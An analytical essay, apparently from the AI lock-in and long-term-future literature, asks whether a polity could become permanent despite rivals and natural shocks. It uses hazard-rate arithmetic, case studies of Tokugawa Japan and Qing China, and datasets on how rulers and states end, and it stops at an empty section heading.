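# Can a political order become permanent while rivals and outside shocks remain?

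## What does it take for a polity to become permanent?

A polity is a group organised under one government, such as a city-state, an empire or a world government. Historians have long asked why polities fall. Whether one could become permanent is a newer question, and most of the people who ask it study the long-term future or artificial intelligence (AI), because AI might remove some of the usual causes of collapse. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to one external cause, competition from other countries, and two internal ones, resistance at home and the difficulty of handing power to a successor.

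In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a 1950s in which Stalin could upload his mind or train an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would never die, and no one would be left to plot against him. MacAskill writes that such a regime could persist indefinitely "absent external interference". That is a big assumption, since Stalin's actual government faced a nuclear-armed rival. The example leaves open whether a government without internal enemies would last forever or only until an outsider ended it.

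Some writers reject the premise that AI can remove a regime's internal threats. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because a ruler cannot threaten an algorithm as he can an official, an AI system can only simulate loyalty to the party, and automation will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue nearly the opposite in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but would find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters. Which view is right depends mainly on whether anyone learns to give AI systems lasting goals. If nobody does, the internal threats will remain and perhaps grow. Granting the premise is still useful because it leaves outside threats as the only limit to consider.

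### Lock-in, and what would have to last

This literature usually calls a lasting outcome "lock-in". Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the term in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on what would become feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An important feature of the long-term future locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is significantly less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-negligible probability.

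On this definition, lock-in doesn't require the world to stop changing. Human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is the moment when independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used "lock-in" for a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that version because it depends on who has the ability to make the change, which is hard to determine when beings were built not to want it. MacAskill adopts their definition but concedes that there is no clear threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

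A permanent polity is therefore only one sort of lock-in, and the phrase is ambiguous because what lasts could be a regime, a state or a set of values. A regime is a ruling group together with the rules by which it holds power. A state is the territory and the apparatus of government, which a new regime can take over. Values are the aims that either of them serves. Often one of these lasts while another changes. Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021), in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, study 68 dynastic collapses in China and note that some were transfers between ruling families in which much of the bureaucracy and the economy carried on. After Mao's death, the Communist Party kept power in China while Deng Xiaoping moved the country towards a market economy, so the regime outlived much of its own programme. MacAskill's example of durable values is the United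 States Constitution, whose liberal principles have survived many changes of government in modified but recognisable form. He thinks the persistence of values matters much more than that of any regime.

The choice of what counts as a state's end also affects estimates of how long states last. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge hosts a database of state lifespans called the Mortality of States. Its compilers planned to code each ending as a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a dynastic shift. A researcher who counts every dynastic shift as an ending will find shorter lifespans than one who counts only the disappearance of the state.

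### Causes from inside and outside

Internal decay is anything that would bring down a polity even if no other polity existed, such as failed successions, coups, rebellions, or administration that costs more than it yields. External competition is pressure from other polities through war, threats, economic growth or example. An external shock is a disruption from outside that no rival intends.

Internal and external causes of decline are hard to tell apart. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) offers a purely internal account. In its model, an empire's territory grows at a fixed rate minus an administrative burden that grows exponentially. Territory peaks when the two are equal and shrinks from then on. The paper's real-world example of this burden is Britain's Colonial Service, which went from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around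 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. The curve fits fourteen empires well, but three of them, Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan and Napoleonic France, were defeated by foreign armies. Since the equation has no term for rivals, this suggests that a rise-and-fall curve can match a territorial record whatever caused the fall.

Pressure from outside can work through at least five channels:

- A rival can conquer the polity, as the Allies conquered Germany twelve years into Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich".
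- Fear of a rival can push a government into reforms that change what it is; Japan, which had almost given up guns in its isolation, rearmed with them after an American fleet arrived in 1853.
- Rivals can outgrow a polity, so that it loses no territory and still becomes too weak to hold its own.
- The polity's own elite can lose faith on seeing that foreigners live better, which is part of how the economist Bryan Caplan explains the end of Soviet communism.
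- An eruption, a drought or an asteroid impact can destroy the harvests and revenues on which the government depends.

Caplan connects two of these channels in a 2005 post on the blog Econlib summarising his work on totalitarianism. He argues that a totalitarian government risks demoralising its future leaders if it lets them see the outside world, but falls dangerously behind its rivals if it shuts that world out.

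Writers on permanence have proposed two ways a polity could escape outside pressure. One is global monopoly, in which one polity or coalition holds military and economic power that no one can contest. Caplan and 80,000 Hours both observe that a global totalitarian government would face no pressure from other states, and Caplan therefore names movement towards world government as the great political danger. Finnveden and colleagues make global monopoly a condition of their central claim. They argue that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself against external threats, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years.

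The other escape is stable deterrence, in which rivals remain but would lose more than they could gain by attacking. Caplan wrote in Econlib (2009) that with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, Soviet communism "could have lasted forever". This is hard to reconcile with his 2005 dilemma, in which freer neighbours wear a regime down without attacking it. MacAskill's more general version relies on defence-dominance, a condition in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. The result would be a perpetual balance of power in which no state could dominate all the others. Both escapes deal with rivals, so a polity would still need some other protection from natural disasters.

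### How low the risk must go

A polity's hazard rate is the chance per year that it will end, given that it has survived so far. We can use this rate to describe how far the risk of ending would have to fall for a polity to become permanent. The idea comes from the study of lifespans, and *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* formally defines it as the probability of death within a short interval, given survival to its start, divided by the length of the interval. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*ht*) and the mean lifetime is 1/*h*. If several causes act independently, their hazards add.

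Suppose a hypothetical polity has a 0.4% annual risk of collapse from internal causes and a 0.1% risk from external ones. The total risk is 0.5% a year, so its mean life is 200 years. This is at least the right order of magnitude, since *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* gives a median of around 200 years for premodern societies. If AI removed the internal risk completely and the external risk stayed the same, the polity's mean life would rise to 1,000 years.

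| Case | Total hazard per year | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hazards present | 0.5% | 200 years | 0.7% |
| External hazard removed | 0.4% | 250 years | 1.8% |
| Internal hazard removed | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |

Perfect internal security would make this invented polity last five times as long on average, because outsiders cause one in five of its endings. In general, if outsiders cause a share *p* of endings, removing every other cause multiplies mean life by 1/*p*. The history of how states ended therefore helps estimate how much longer internal security could make future ones last. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of agrarian states in the Old World in which 30% collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. At those proportions, a state that eliminated internal collapse would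 last only about 1.4 times as long.

Permanence requires far more. A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires e^(−1,000,000*h*) = 0.9, which gives a hazard of about one in ten million a year. Even without internal troubles, the invented polity faces an outside hazard roughly ten thousand times too high. The total must also cover natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that these carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century of human extinction or a collapse without recovery. Spread evenly over the years, that is one in a million a year, ten times the limit for all hazards combined. They expect a civilisation run by AI to be much hardier than humans are today, which it would have to be to stay within that limit.

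### Why history is less tidy

The arithmetic assumes that hazards are constant and that they are independent. Neither holds for the states of the past.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested the first assumption on 324 premodern states spanning five millennia in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They report that the risk of termination rises over a state's first 200 years and then levels off, which allowed a few states to persist for millennia. A single average hazard would therefore overstate the risk to a young state and understate the risk to an old one. In future the hazard might also fall over time, and this matters more for permanence than its starting level, because any constant hazard, however small, eventually ends every polity. MacAskill describes a government that secures itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on,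 which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that such a government has a 5% chance of falling in the first period, and that this chance halves each time the period doubles. The risks over all periods then add up to 10%, and the government has about a 90% chance of never falling.

The assumption that internal and external threats are independent fails more seriously, because weak states invite attack. In 1644 the rebel leader Li Zicheng took Beijing and the last Ming emperor to rule there killed himself. The Qing, who came from Manchuria, then fought the remnants of the court until 1662, so the choice between rebellion and conquest as the cause of the Ming's fall is almost arbitrary. Defeat abroad can also increase unrest at home, as when Russia's defeats by Japan contributed to the revolution of 1905. Natural shocks also interact with internal weakness. Gao and colleagues,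 who use the frequency of warfare as a measure of stress, find that smaller eruptions could end a dynasty already in trouble, while larger ones could do so without much visible stress beforehand. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

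A shock can increase one danger to a polity while reducing another. *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* links eruptions to poor Nile floods in Ptolemaic Egypt, and also to the start of revolts and the end of fighting with the rival Seleukid Empire.

So the figure of 1,000 years could be too high or too low. If rivals mostly attack states that are already failing, a government that never fails would face fewer attacks, so preventing internal collapse would also reduce the external hazard. But its rivals may have the same technology. In the simulation of Old World states, the largest empires all collapse from within, because few neighbours are strong enough to invade them, and each collapse removes a threat to the surrounding states. If AI prevented internal collapse everywhere, those threats would remain, and the external hazard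 could rise above anything in the historical record.

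## Did outsiders end Tokugawa Japan and imperial China?

The Tokugawa family governed Japan from 1603 to 1868 as shoguns, hereditary military rulers who held power in the name of a figurehead emperor. China had emperors from 221 BC until 1912, the last of them from the Qing dynasty, which took Beijing in 1644. Western warships reached both countries in force in the mid-nineteenth century, and both governments fell within a lifetime. Both are now standard examples of stable orders that ended because outsiders arrived.

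Japanese lords overthrew the last shogun, and Chinese provinces broke away from the Qing. No foreign army removed either government. How much outsiders contributed depends on what those lords and provinces would probably have done if foreign warships had never come. Internal causes are at least plausible, since both governments were more than 260 years old, and Scheffer and colleagues found that older states are at greater risk of ending.

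### How the Tokugawa controlled their lords

Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, won the decisive battle of a long civil war in 1600 and then came to terms with his surviving rivals. *A History of Japan, 1582–1941* (Cullen, 2003) calls the settlement a compromise because Ieyasu did not try to build a unified state. Some 260 lords kept their own territories, called domains. According to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018), the shogun directly ruled only about 15% of the country and had no right to tax the rest, where the lords kept their own armies, laws and taxes. Most domains were tiny, but eighteen were large enough for their lords to act almost like sovereigns. Four of these, led by Satsuma and Choshu in the south-west, eventually overthrew the shogunate.

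The settlement could last only while no large domain grew rich or well armed enough to reopen the war. Under a system known as alternate attendance, lords spent half their time in Edo, the shogun's capital (now Tokyo), and left their families there as hostages when they went home. Keeping two households also drained their treasuries.

The shogunate controlled firearms for the same reason. Japanese armies were using guns in large numbers by 1575. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Transformation of Japan after the Meiji Restoration* (2017), a blog history, the shogunate feared that a lord would stockpile guns for a rebellion. In 1607 it confined all gunmakers to the town of Nagahama, forbade them to pass on their knowledge and required its approval for every order, which it seldom gave. It later restricted gunpowder and ammunition too, and most gunmakers closed their shops.

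Foreign contact was dangerous because trade and allies abroad could make a disaffected lord independent enough to restart the civil war. In the 1630s the shogunate, which had already outlawed Christianity, expelled the Portuguese and banned Japanese ships from going abroad. It left Nagasaki as the one major port for foreign trade, open only to Chinese and Dutch ships. Cullen thinks the shogunate expelled the Portuguese less for their religion than for their numbers, their marriages to Japanese people and their friendships with lords.

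These gun controls fit the account of Japan's disarmament that Forethought's report on lock-in takes from Jared Diamond, but that account dates the rearmament too late, to the American fleet's visit in 1853. The shogunate ordered its forces to fire on Russian ships in 1807 and on all European ships from 1825, which they could hardly have done without cannon, and it had officials in charge of coastal defence by 1845. Fear of outsiders had therefore already started the rearmament, and the American visit sped it up. The gun controls better illustrate a conflict between two kinds of security, because they protected the shogun from his own lords but left the country poorly armed against outsiders.

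### From Perry's arrival to the fall of the shogunate

Japan's seclusion worked for two centuries partly because foreigners had little reason to test it. In the seventeenth century the European powers were fighting one another, and their commercial interest moved south towards India. Japan's fear that the wars of the Ming–Qing transition would spread had also faded by the 1690s. Cullen counts only three years in the eighteenth century when Western vessels appeared off Japan, apart from the few ships that traded at Nagasaki.

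Britain's defeat of China in 1842 showed that this had changed. That year the shogunate, seeing that its order to fire on foreign ships could provoke a war, amended the order and allowed help for crews in distress. The Dutch king also sent the shogun a letter in 1844, according to the National Library of Australia. So the government was not completely surprised when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived off Edo Bay in July 1853 with four American warships and demanded that Japan open itself to foreigners.

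The shogunate's difficulty was political, because the shogun had always kept foreign policy to himself but had no national army or treasury to carry out a risky one. Abe Masahiro, the head of his council, therefore asked a wide range of lords for advice, as Japanese Wiki Corpus' *Bakumatsu (幕末)* recounts. This let the domains argue about a subject from which the shogunate had previously excluded them.

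The first agreement, in 1854, let American ships take on coal at two ports, and few lords objected. A trade treaty in 1858 met more opposition. According to *The Tokugawa's External Threats*, a lecture outline from Shippensburg University, the shogun's chief councillor, Hotta Masayoshi, negotiated the treaty and sought the emperor's consent, but the court in Kyoto refused and Hotta resigned. His successor, Ii Naosuke, signed it anyway and punished the critics. The treaty opened five ports, limited Japan's tariffs and placed foreign residents under the law of their own consuls. Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands soon obtained similar terms, and the Japanese came to call these agreements the "unequal treaties".

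The shogunate asked for the emperor's approval and then acted without it, which gave its opponents a rival source of authority. According to the encyclopedia entry *Meiji Revolution*, the activists first urged their lords to rebuild Japan's military strength, then looked to the emperor, and finally attacked the shogunate itself. In 1860 a group of them assassinated Ii.

Satsuma and Choshu learned firsthand how strong the foreigners were. After Satsuma men killed a British merchant in 1862, British ships bombarded the domain's capital, Kagoshima. Choshu tried to enforce the old policy of expulsion by firing on passing vessels, and in 1864 British, French, Dutch and American ships shelled its shore batteries. Leaders in both domains gave up on driving foreigners out by force and bought Western weapons. In 1866 they formed a secret alliance, and a campaign by the shogunate against Choshu failed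 that summer.

Two deaths then deprived the old order of much of its remaining support. The twenty-year-old shogun died in August 1866, and the emperor, who had strongly supported the shogun's authority, died five months later. The new shogun, Yoshinobu, wanted to control the revenue from foreign trade at Osaka and planned to centralise the government. Koyama and colleagues cite the historian W. G. Beasley's view that these plans hastened the civil war, because Satsuma and Choshu feared they would soon lose their chance. Yoshinobu formally returned power to the throne in November 1867, but the allies seized the palace in January 1868 and defeated his army.

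The victors governed in the name of the young Meiji emperor, and the change of 1868 is called the Meiji Restoration after him. They dropped the anti-foreign slogans they had campaigned on, replaced the domains with prefectures, disarmed the samurai (the warrior class they belonged to) and introduced conscription and public schooling. JICA, Japan's development agency, puts the death toll at about 35,000, including those killed in a last samurai rebellion in 1877.

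### Was the shogunate already failing?

Beasley's *The Meiji Restoration* (2018, first published in the 1970s) traces the events of 1868 to a growing sense of national danger and pride after contact with the West. Beasley rejects economic distress and class struggle as their origin. According to the blogger ahorbinski's notes on the book, he did think earlier social and economic change had shaped the outcome, especially the reforms that followed the Restoration. Cullen agrees with Beasley about the main cause and writes that Japan "was not a country in progressive crisis before 1868". Food output was high, coastal trade may have been the largest in the world, and nobody had seriously challenged the shogunate in the eighteenth century.

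Japan had plenty of problems despite this stability. Cullen himself describes a persistent fiscal crisis that could not end while the settlement of 1600 stood, because the shogun could not impose national taxes. Country Studies' *Decline of the Tokugawa* stresses famine, unrest and the shogunate's habit of answering institutional problems with moral campaigns. In 1837 an uprising against officials and merchants in Osaka lasted only a day but made a dramatic impression. The government responded with censorship and a ban on luxuries.

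E. Herbert Norman, a Canadian diplomat, offers a more ambitious internal explanation in his 1940 Marxist account, the main subject of Willamette University's *Interpretations of the Meiji Restoration*. He argues that lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogunate with money from the great merchants of Osaka, to whom the lords were deeply in debt, and that they benefited from rural unrest. He calls the Restoration largely "the harvest of peasant revolt".

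Some of Norman's evidence points the other way. The merchants lived off their loans to the warrior class and had no wish to destroy it. By his account, the peasant revolts were most bitter and prolonged in the rich domains that opposed the shogun. If revolt from below had been decisive, Satsuma and Choshu should have been among the first governments to fall. Instead, reforms in the decades before Perry rescued their finances at the peasants' expense and left them better able to pay for a war. Domain politics helps explain who won in 1868 more than why the contest broke out in the 1860s.

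The debt was also partly a result of foreign pressure. Conrad Totman, whom Koyama and colleagues quote, attributes the fiscal troubles of several domains in these years partly to the unusual cost of defending the coast. He writes that foreign threats also made demands that the shogunate "as it existed could not satisfy". A historian who lists bankruptcy as an internal cause is therefore counting some effects of foreign pressure as internal.

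Newer work looks at a longer period. Karube's *The 'Long Revolution' in Modern Japan* (2018) revives the nineteenth-century writer Fukuzawa Yukichi's view that resentment of hereditary rank produced the upheaval. This could explain why the new rulers abolished their own samurai class, which coastal defence alone didn't obviously require. But low-ranking samurai had resented the system for generations without overthrowing it. In Foreign Press Center Japan's *Analyzing the Meiji Restoration* (2018), Karube and Hiroshi Mitani warn against picturing the supporters of the shogun and of the emperor as two opposed camps. The shogunate had begun to modernise the navy and had approved the first railway before it fell. Its enemies adopted much the same programme, which a shared danger explains better than either side's doctrines do.

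Without Western pressure, the shogunate would probably have lasted well beyond 1868. It had survived worse famines than any it faced in the 1860s, and with no treaty to sign, it would not have sought the imperial court's approval or brought the large domains into foreign policy. Its revenue would still have been unable to grow, however, while a few domains grew stronger. Over several more decades, those domains might have taken over the shogunate or reduced it to a title, but it is much harder to see why they would have abolished themselves in favour of a central state.

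### In China, dynasties fell and the system stayed

In China, the fall of a dynasty differed from the end of the imperial system, which consisted of an emperor and a central bureaucracy. For most of the system's last thousand years, the bureaucracy recruited its officials through examinations in the Confucian classics. Dynasties ended often, and in different ways.

- **Qin.** Revolts destroyed the first imperial dynasty within four years of its founder's death in 210 BC, without any foreign invasion.
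- **Sui.** Rebels ended this dynasty in 618, after costly failed attacks on a kingdom in Korea had exhausted the country.
- **Southern Song.** The Mongols completed their conquest in 1279, after decades of war.
- **Yuan.** The Mongols' own dynasty lost China in 1368 to Chinese rebels, following years of flood and famine.

The fall of the Ming is hard to classify as either revolt or invasion, because rebels took the capital before the Qing armies arrived. The fall of the Sui is also hard to classify, because they started the foreign war that led to it. In each of these cases, someone eventually restored or took over the imperial title. Conquerors from the steppe and Manchuria found emperors and officials as useful as Chinese rebels did. Neither invasion nor revolt had been enough to end the imperial system, so its end in 1912 needs some further explanation.

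### The Qing between rebels and foreign powers

Before the First Opium War of 1839–42, every major invasion of China had come from the north. Britain attacked from the sea, took Hong Kong and forced the Qing to open Shanghai and other ports. In 1850, before the dynasty had adjusted, the Taiping Rebellion broke out in the south. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the imperial examinations and believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers held Nanjing for eleven years, and the war killed at least 20 million people.

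Outsiders both worsened this crisis and helped to end it. An Anglo-French expedition defeated the Qing in a second war between 1856 and 1860. Russia took advantage of the war, and in 1858 China ceded it 600,000 square kilometres to avoid fighting on two fronts. But once Britain and France had the treaties they wanted, they helped the dynasty fight the Taiping, because a Qing collapse would have put those treaties at risk.

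The rebellion also changed how China was governed. To defeat the Taiping, the court let provincial officials raise their own armies and collect a new tax on goods in transit. It took back some of these powers after 1864, but the provinces kept any tax left over after sending an agreed sum to Beijing. The central government did not know about much of this money. Koyama and colleagues report that the state's recorded silver income rose from 105 million taels in 1903 to 235 million in 1908, as provinces expecting fiscal reform declared revenue they had been hiding.

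From the 1860s, Chinese provincial leaders built arsenals, shipyards and military academies in what they called the Self-Strengthening Movement. The court let them acquire Western weapons but resisted wider changes, and conservatives denounced reformers as traitors. Ordinary people often objected too. China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line near Shanghai, was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest.

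Japan's victory in the war of 1894–95 discredited this cautious approach. China lost Taiwan and had to pay a huge indemnity to a country its officials had long regarded as a lesser neighbour. Five years later the court backed the Boxers, a popular movement against foreigners, and an alliance of eight powers occupied Beijing. The dynasty committed itself to Japanese-style reform of the army, schools and government only after that.

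The best-known reform was the abolition of the examinations in 1905, according to the blogger Pseudoerasmus (2014) in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*. For centuries the examinations had given ambitious families a reason to study the official doctrine and hope for a post from the emperor. The reforms also created provincial assemblies, where local elites could organise without the emperor. After soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in October 1911, these assemblies played a leading part as province after province declared independence. The six-year-old emperor abdicated in February 1912.

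Foreign threats brought down the Qing in good part through the reforms they provoked. Without any reform, the dynasty might have lasted a little longer, though after 1901 it would have been more exposed to another invasion. The damage to the monarchy was lasting. Yuan Shikai, the general who became president, tried to make himself emperor at the end of 1915, but provincial rebellions forced him to give up within months. In earlier centuries, a general in his position would have had a fair chance of founding a dynasty.

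### Why the same threat united Japan and divided China

In *Politics, Economics, and the International Environment in the Meiji and Taisho Periods*, Toyama asks why Japan became an industrial empire while China became what he calls a semi-colony, though the same powers put pressure on both at about the same time. China had been the more centralised of the two, and it had many would-be reformers. A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* cites Li Hongzhang, a powerful provincial governor who wanted development as much as many Japanese leaders did.

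Koyama and colleagues answer with a model in which the decisive difference is size. They represent a country as a line of length χ that pays tax *y* per unit. A threat of strength Λ strikes one or both ends and weakens by α per unit travelled inland. The government builds military and administrative capacity *M* at one base, at a cost of *m*₀ + θ*M*², and this capacity weakens by β per unit of distance from the base. If the threat reaches more than a short length δ of unprotected territory, the people there revolt and the government falls.

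Suppose a single government faces a serious threat from only one side. It puts its base near that frontier and needs a capacity of *M* = Λ − αδ. This formula doesn't include the length of the country, so a larger country doesn't need more capacity and can easily defend itself. China was in this position while its main enemies came from the steppe, which explains why the Qing kept their capital and much of their administration in the north.

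If serious threats come from the left and the right, a single government has to cover both ends from one base. It then needs

*M* = (Λₗ + Λᵣ)/2 + βχ/2 − (α + β)δ.

The capacity a country needs now grows with its length. The cost of capacity rises with its square, but tax revenue rises only in proportion to the country's length, so a large enough country can't pay for it. Two governments could each guard the nearer frontier at modest cost, but each would have to pay the fixed cost *m*₀, which a small country can't afford.

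The paper's numerical example gives Japan a length of 2 and China a length of 18, to match China's eighteen core provinces. The steppe threat to China has strength 20. The other values are *y* = 10, *m*₀ = 10, θ = 0.1, α = 4, β = 8 and δ = 0.4. The table applies the formulas to these numbers and adds a new threat, with a strength of 5 chosen for illustration.

| Country and threats | Governments | Tax revenue | Total cost | Balance |
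|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, no threat | Two | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Japan, 5 at each end | Two | 20 | 22.3 | −2.3 |
| Japan, 5 at each end | One | 20 | 16.7 | +3.3 |
| China, steppe only | One | 180 | 43.9 | +136.1 |
| China, steppe and sea | One | 180 | 645.2 | −465.2 |
| China, steppe and sea | Two | 180 | 55.0 | +125.0 |

In the model, a divided Japan barely covers its costs without an outside threat, and fails once the threat at each end exceeds 1.6. A united Japan survives up to 6.8. For China the effect is reversed. A modest threat from the sea makes central government too expensive to sustain and division affordable. Being smaller doesn't always help, though. Korea and Vietnam were smaller than Japan and lost their independence, which fits the model's prediction that very small states fail whether or not they are united.

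The model also accounts for the difference in reform between Japan and China. A government that must project power across its whole territory needs no extra resources to overcome local resistance to land surveys, railways and schools. In a large, divided country, each government concentrates on its own frontier and can't reach the interior. Koyama and colleagues support this with evidence that the public resisted reform in both countries. In the 1870s, some Japanese peasants revolted because they believed that officials were draining people's blood and sending it down the telegraph wires to foreigners. The Meiji government put down the revolts and lowered the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of land value. The Qing lacked the local officials to do either consistently. The resistance in both countries weakens the common explanation that Japanese culture was simply more open to the West.

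The model fits events in China less well. Decentralisation there began mainly as a response to the Taiping, an internal rebellion, and the model doesn't account for rebellions that start without a foreign threat. China's weakness in the interior also predated the Opium Wars, though foreign navies made it far more damaging. *Asia's Little Divergence*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Sng and Moriguchi, argues that a ruler cannot closely monitor officials across a vast country, so he must keep taxes low and government small to stop them exploiting the people.

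Koyama and colleagues say they do not offer a universal account of why states unite or break up, and their model cannot predict which faction will win. It is also a poor guide to how long either order would have lasted in peace, because it leaves out famine, debt and succession. Those omissions are why Japan without a threat and China threatened only from the steppe both stay solvent in the table.

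### What would have happened to the Qing?

The Taiping Rebellion is the best reason to doubt that the Qing would have survived without foreign interference. China's population had grown much faster than its number of officials, and a large rebellion of some kind was likely whether or not Britain attacked in 1839. The Taiping Rebellion itself was partly due to foreigners, because its leader, Hong Xiuquan, took his religion from missionary tracts. Foreign wars also distracted the Qing from fighting the rebels, although foreign officers and guns later helped them. It is fair to guess that China, left to itself, would have changed dynasty in the nineteenth century or soon after.

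The imperial system had much better prospects than the Qing. Hong called himself the Heavenly King, ruled from a palace and held his own examinations, with Christian texts in place of the classics. His government would have been strange, but it would have had a throne and a bureaucracy chosen by examination. Before 1895, few educated Chinese wanted to live without an emperor. The defeats by Japan and the eight powers convinced many of them that the monarchy itself was a source of weakness, and a purely domestic crisis is unlikely to have changed their minds so quickly. The Qing would probably have fallen eventually without outsiders, but the imperial system probably would not have ended in 1912.

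### How much can two isolated cases show?

The changes in Japan and China were connected, so they do not count as two independent cases. The shogunate softened its coastal policy after watching China lose to Britain, and the Qing began serious reform after losing to Japan, which had changed after its own encounter with the West. Both reflect the effects of one event, the arrival of industrial naval power in East Asia. They show that outside pressure can end an old order without conquering it, but we cannot infer from them how often this happens, particularly as people remember these two states because they lasted so long and changed so suddenly.

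Isolation makes the Japanese case especially hard to interpret. Two and a half centuries of peace might mean that the Tokugawa had found an unusually robust form of government, or only that nobody strong enough to break it had tried. The lack of a national army or treasury did little harm while there was no one to fight. This suggests that a state's low risk of collapse in isolation is a poor guide to its risk after contact with outsiders, even if nothing inside the state has changed.

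China was never isolated the way Japan was, and its long exposure to the steppe suggests that outside pressure does not always lead to collapse. Koyama and colleagues argue that a persistent threat from one direction favoured central government, so China's enemies may have helped to preserve the system that new enemies later broke. Earlier pressure might likewise have strengthened Japan. Cullen considers that with more contact Japan might have become a unitary state much sooner, or might have succumbed as other Asian countries did. He regards the question as unanswerable, and two cases cannot settle it.

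## How often have states been ended from outside?

A count of many endings is a better guide than two famous cases to how often outsiders bring down a polity, but the answer depends heavily on what the researcher counts. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* records how dictators lost office after 1945. Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) studies sovereign states that lost their independence. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) describes the state lifespans that Scheffer and colleagues used in *The vulnerability of aging states*. For China, Gao and colleagues link the fall of dynasties to volcanic eruptions, and Chen's *Climate shocks, dynastic cycles and nomadic conquests* (2015) links conquest by nomads to drought.

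| Dataset | Unit | Period | What counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | Authoritarian leader | 1946–2008 | Loss of office, except by natural death or a constitutional procedure |
| Fazal | Sovereign state | From 1816 | Formal loss of control over foreign policy |
| Kemp | State larger than one city | 3100 BC–AD 2021 | Major change in form, function or sovereignty |
| Gao and colleagues | Chinese dynasty or nearby kingdom | AD 1–1911 | The collapse date that historians cite most often |
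| Chen | Chinese dynasty | 221 BC–AD 1911 | Conquest by a nomadic regime |

### Rulers fall mostly to insiders

Svolik's data include 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means, and he could establish how 303 of them fell. Foreign intervention removed 16 of the 303, about 5%. Regime insiders, meaning members of the inner circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed 20. Coups by insiders remain by far the most common way leaders fell when Svolik leaves out those who lasted less than a year.

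The 5% figure probably understates foreign influence. Svolik classes any forced removal by an insider as a coup, so a general who acted with a foreign government's money or encouragement still counts as an insider. The figure is also weak evidence about how regimes end, because a regime can outlast its leader. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power after Brezhnev ousted Khrushchev in 1964.

Some dictators come closer to the hypothetical regime with no internal enemies. Svolik calls a ruler an "established autocrat" once he has taken so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove him. Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century, was one. Removal by allies is the most common danger to a dictator, and rulers who have overcome it tend to stay in office for a long time and leave for rarer reasons. A stroke killed Stalin, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi,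 and a foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein.

### Sovereign states mostly fall to other states

States show nearly the opposite pattern. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on Fazal's article, lists 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, and says that most were violent. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, gives a higher proportion, saying that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The two figures are compatible because the 202 include many states formed after 1816, which had less time to die. Some have existed only since 1945, when conquest became rare.

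The contrast with Svolik's dictators comes partly from the definition. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, and *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) uses much the same test. A state can therefore survive a coup, a revolution or ten years of civil war, provided no other government takes over its diplomacy. The fall of the Qing in 1912 would not count as a death, since the new republic kept its own foreign policy. The definition thus guarantees that other states account for almost every death. The finding that most deaths were violent is informative, because a state can also give up its independence by agreeing to a union.

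Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain a strategic advantage. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so both have a reason to move first. Knowt also lists a weak link between a state's power and its survival. A buffer state's danger comes largely from the relationship between its neighbours, so even perfect order at home would do little to reduce it.

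Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed. The cause of the decline is less clear than the decline itself, because nuclear weapons appeared in the same year as the post-war settlement and we can't tell from the timing alone which was responsible.

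Foreign governments still removed rulers after 1945, but they usually left the state in existence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Svolik's 5% comes from data that begin in 1946, after conquest had become rare. The share of rulers who fell to foreign armies in earlier centuries could have been much higher.

### Dynasties fall to a mixture of causes

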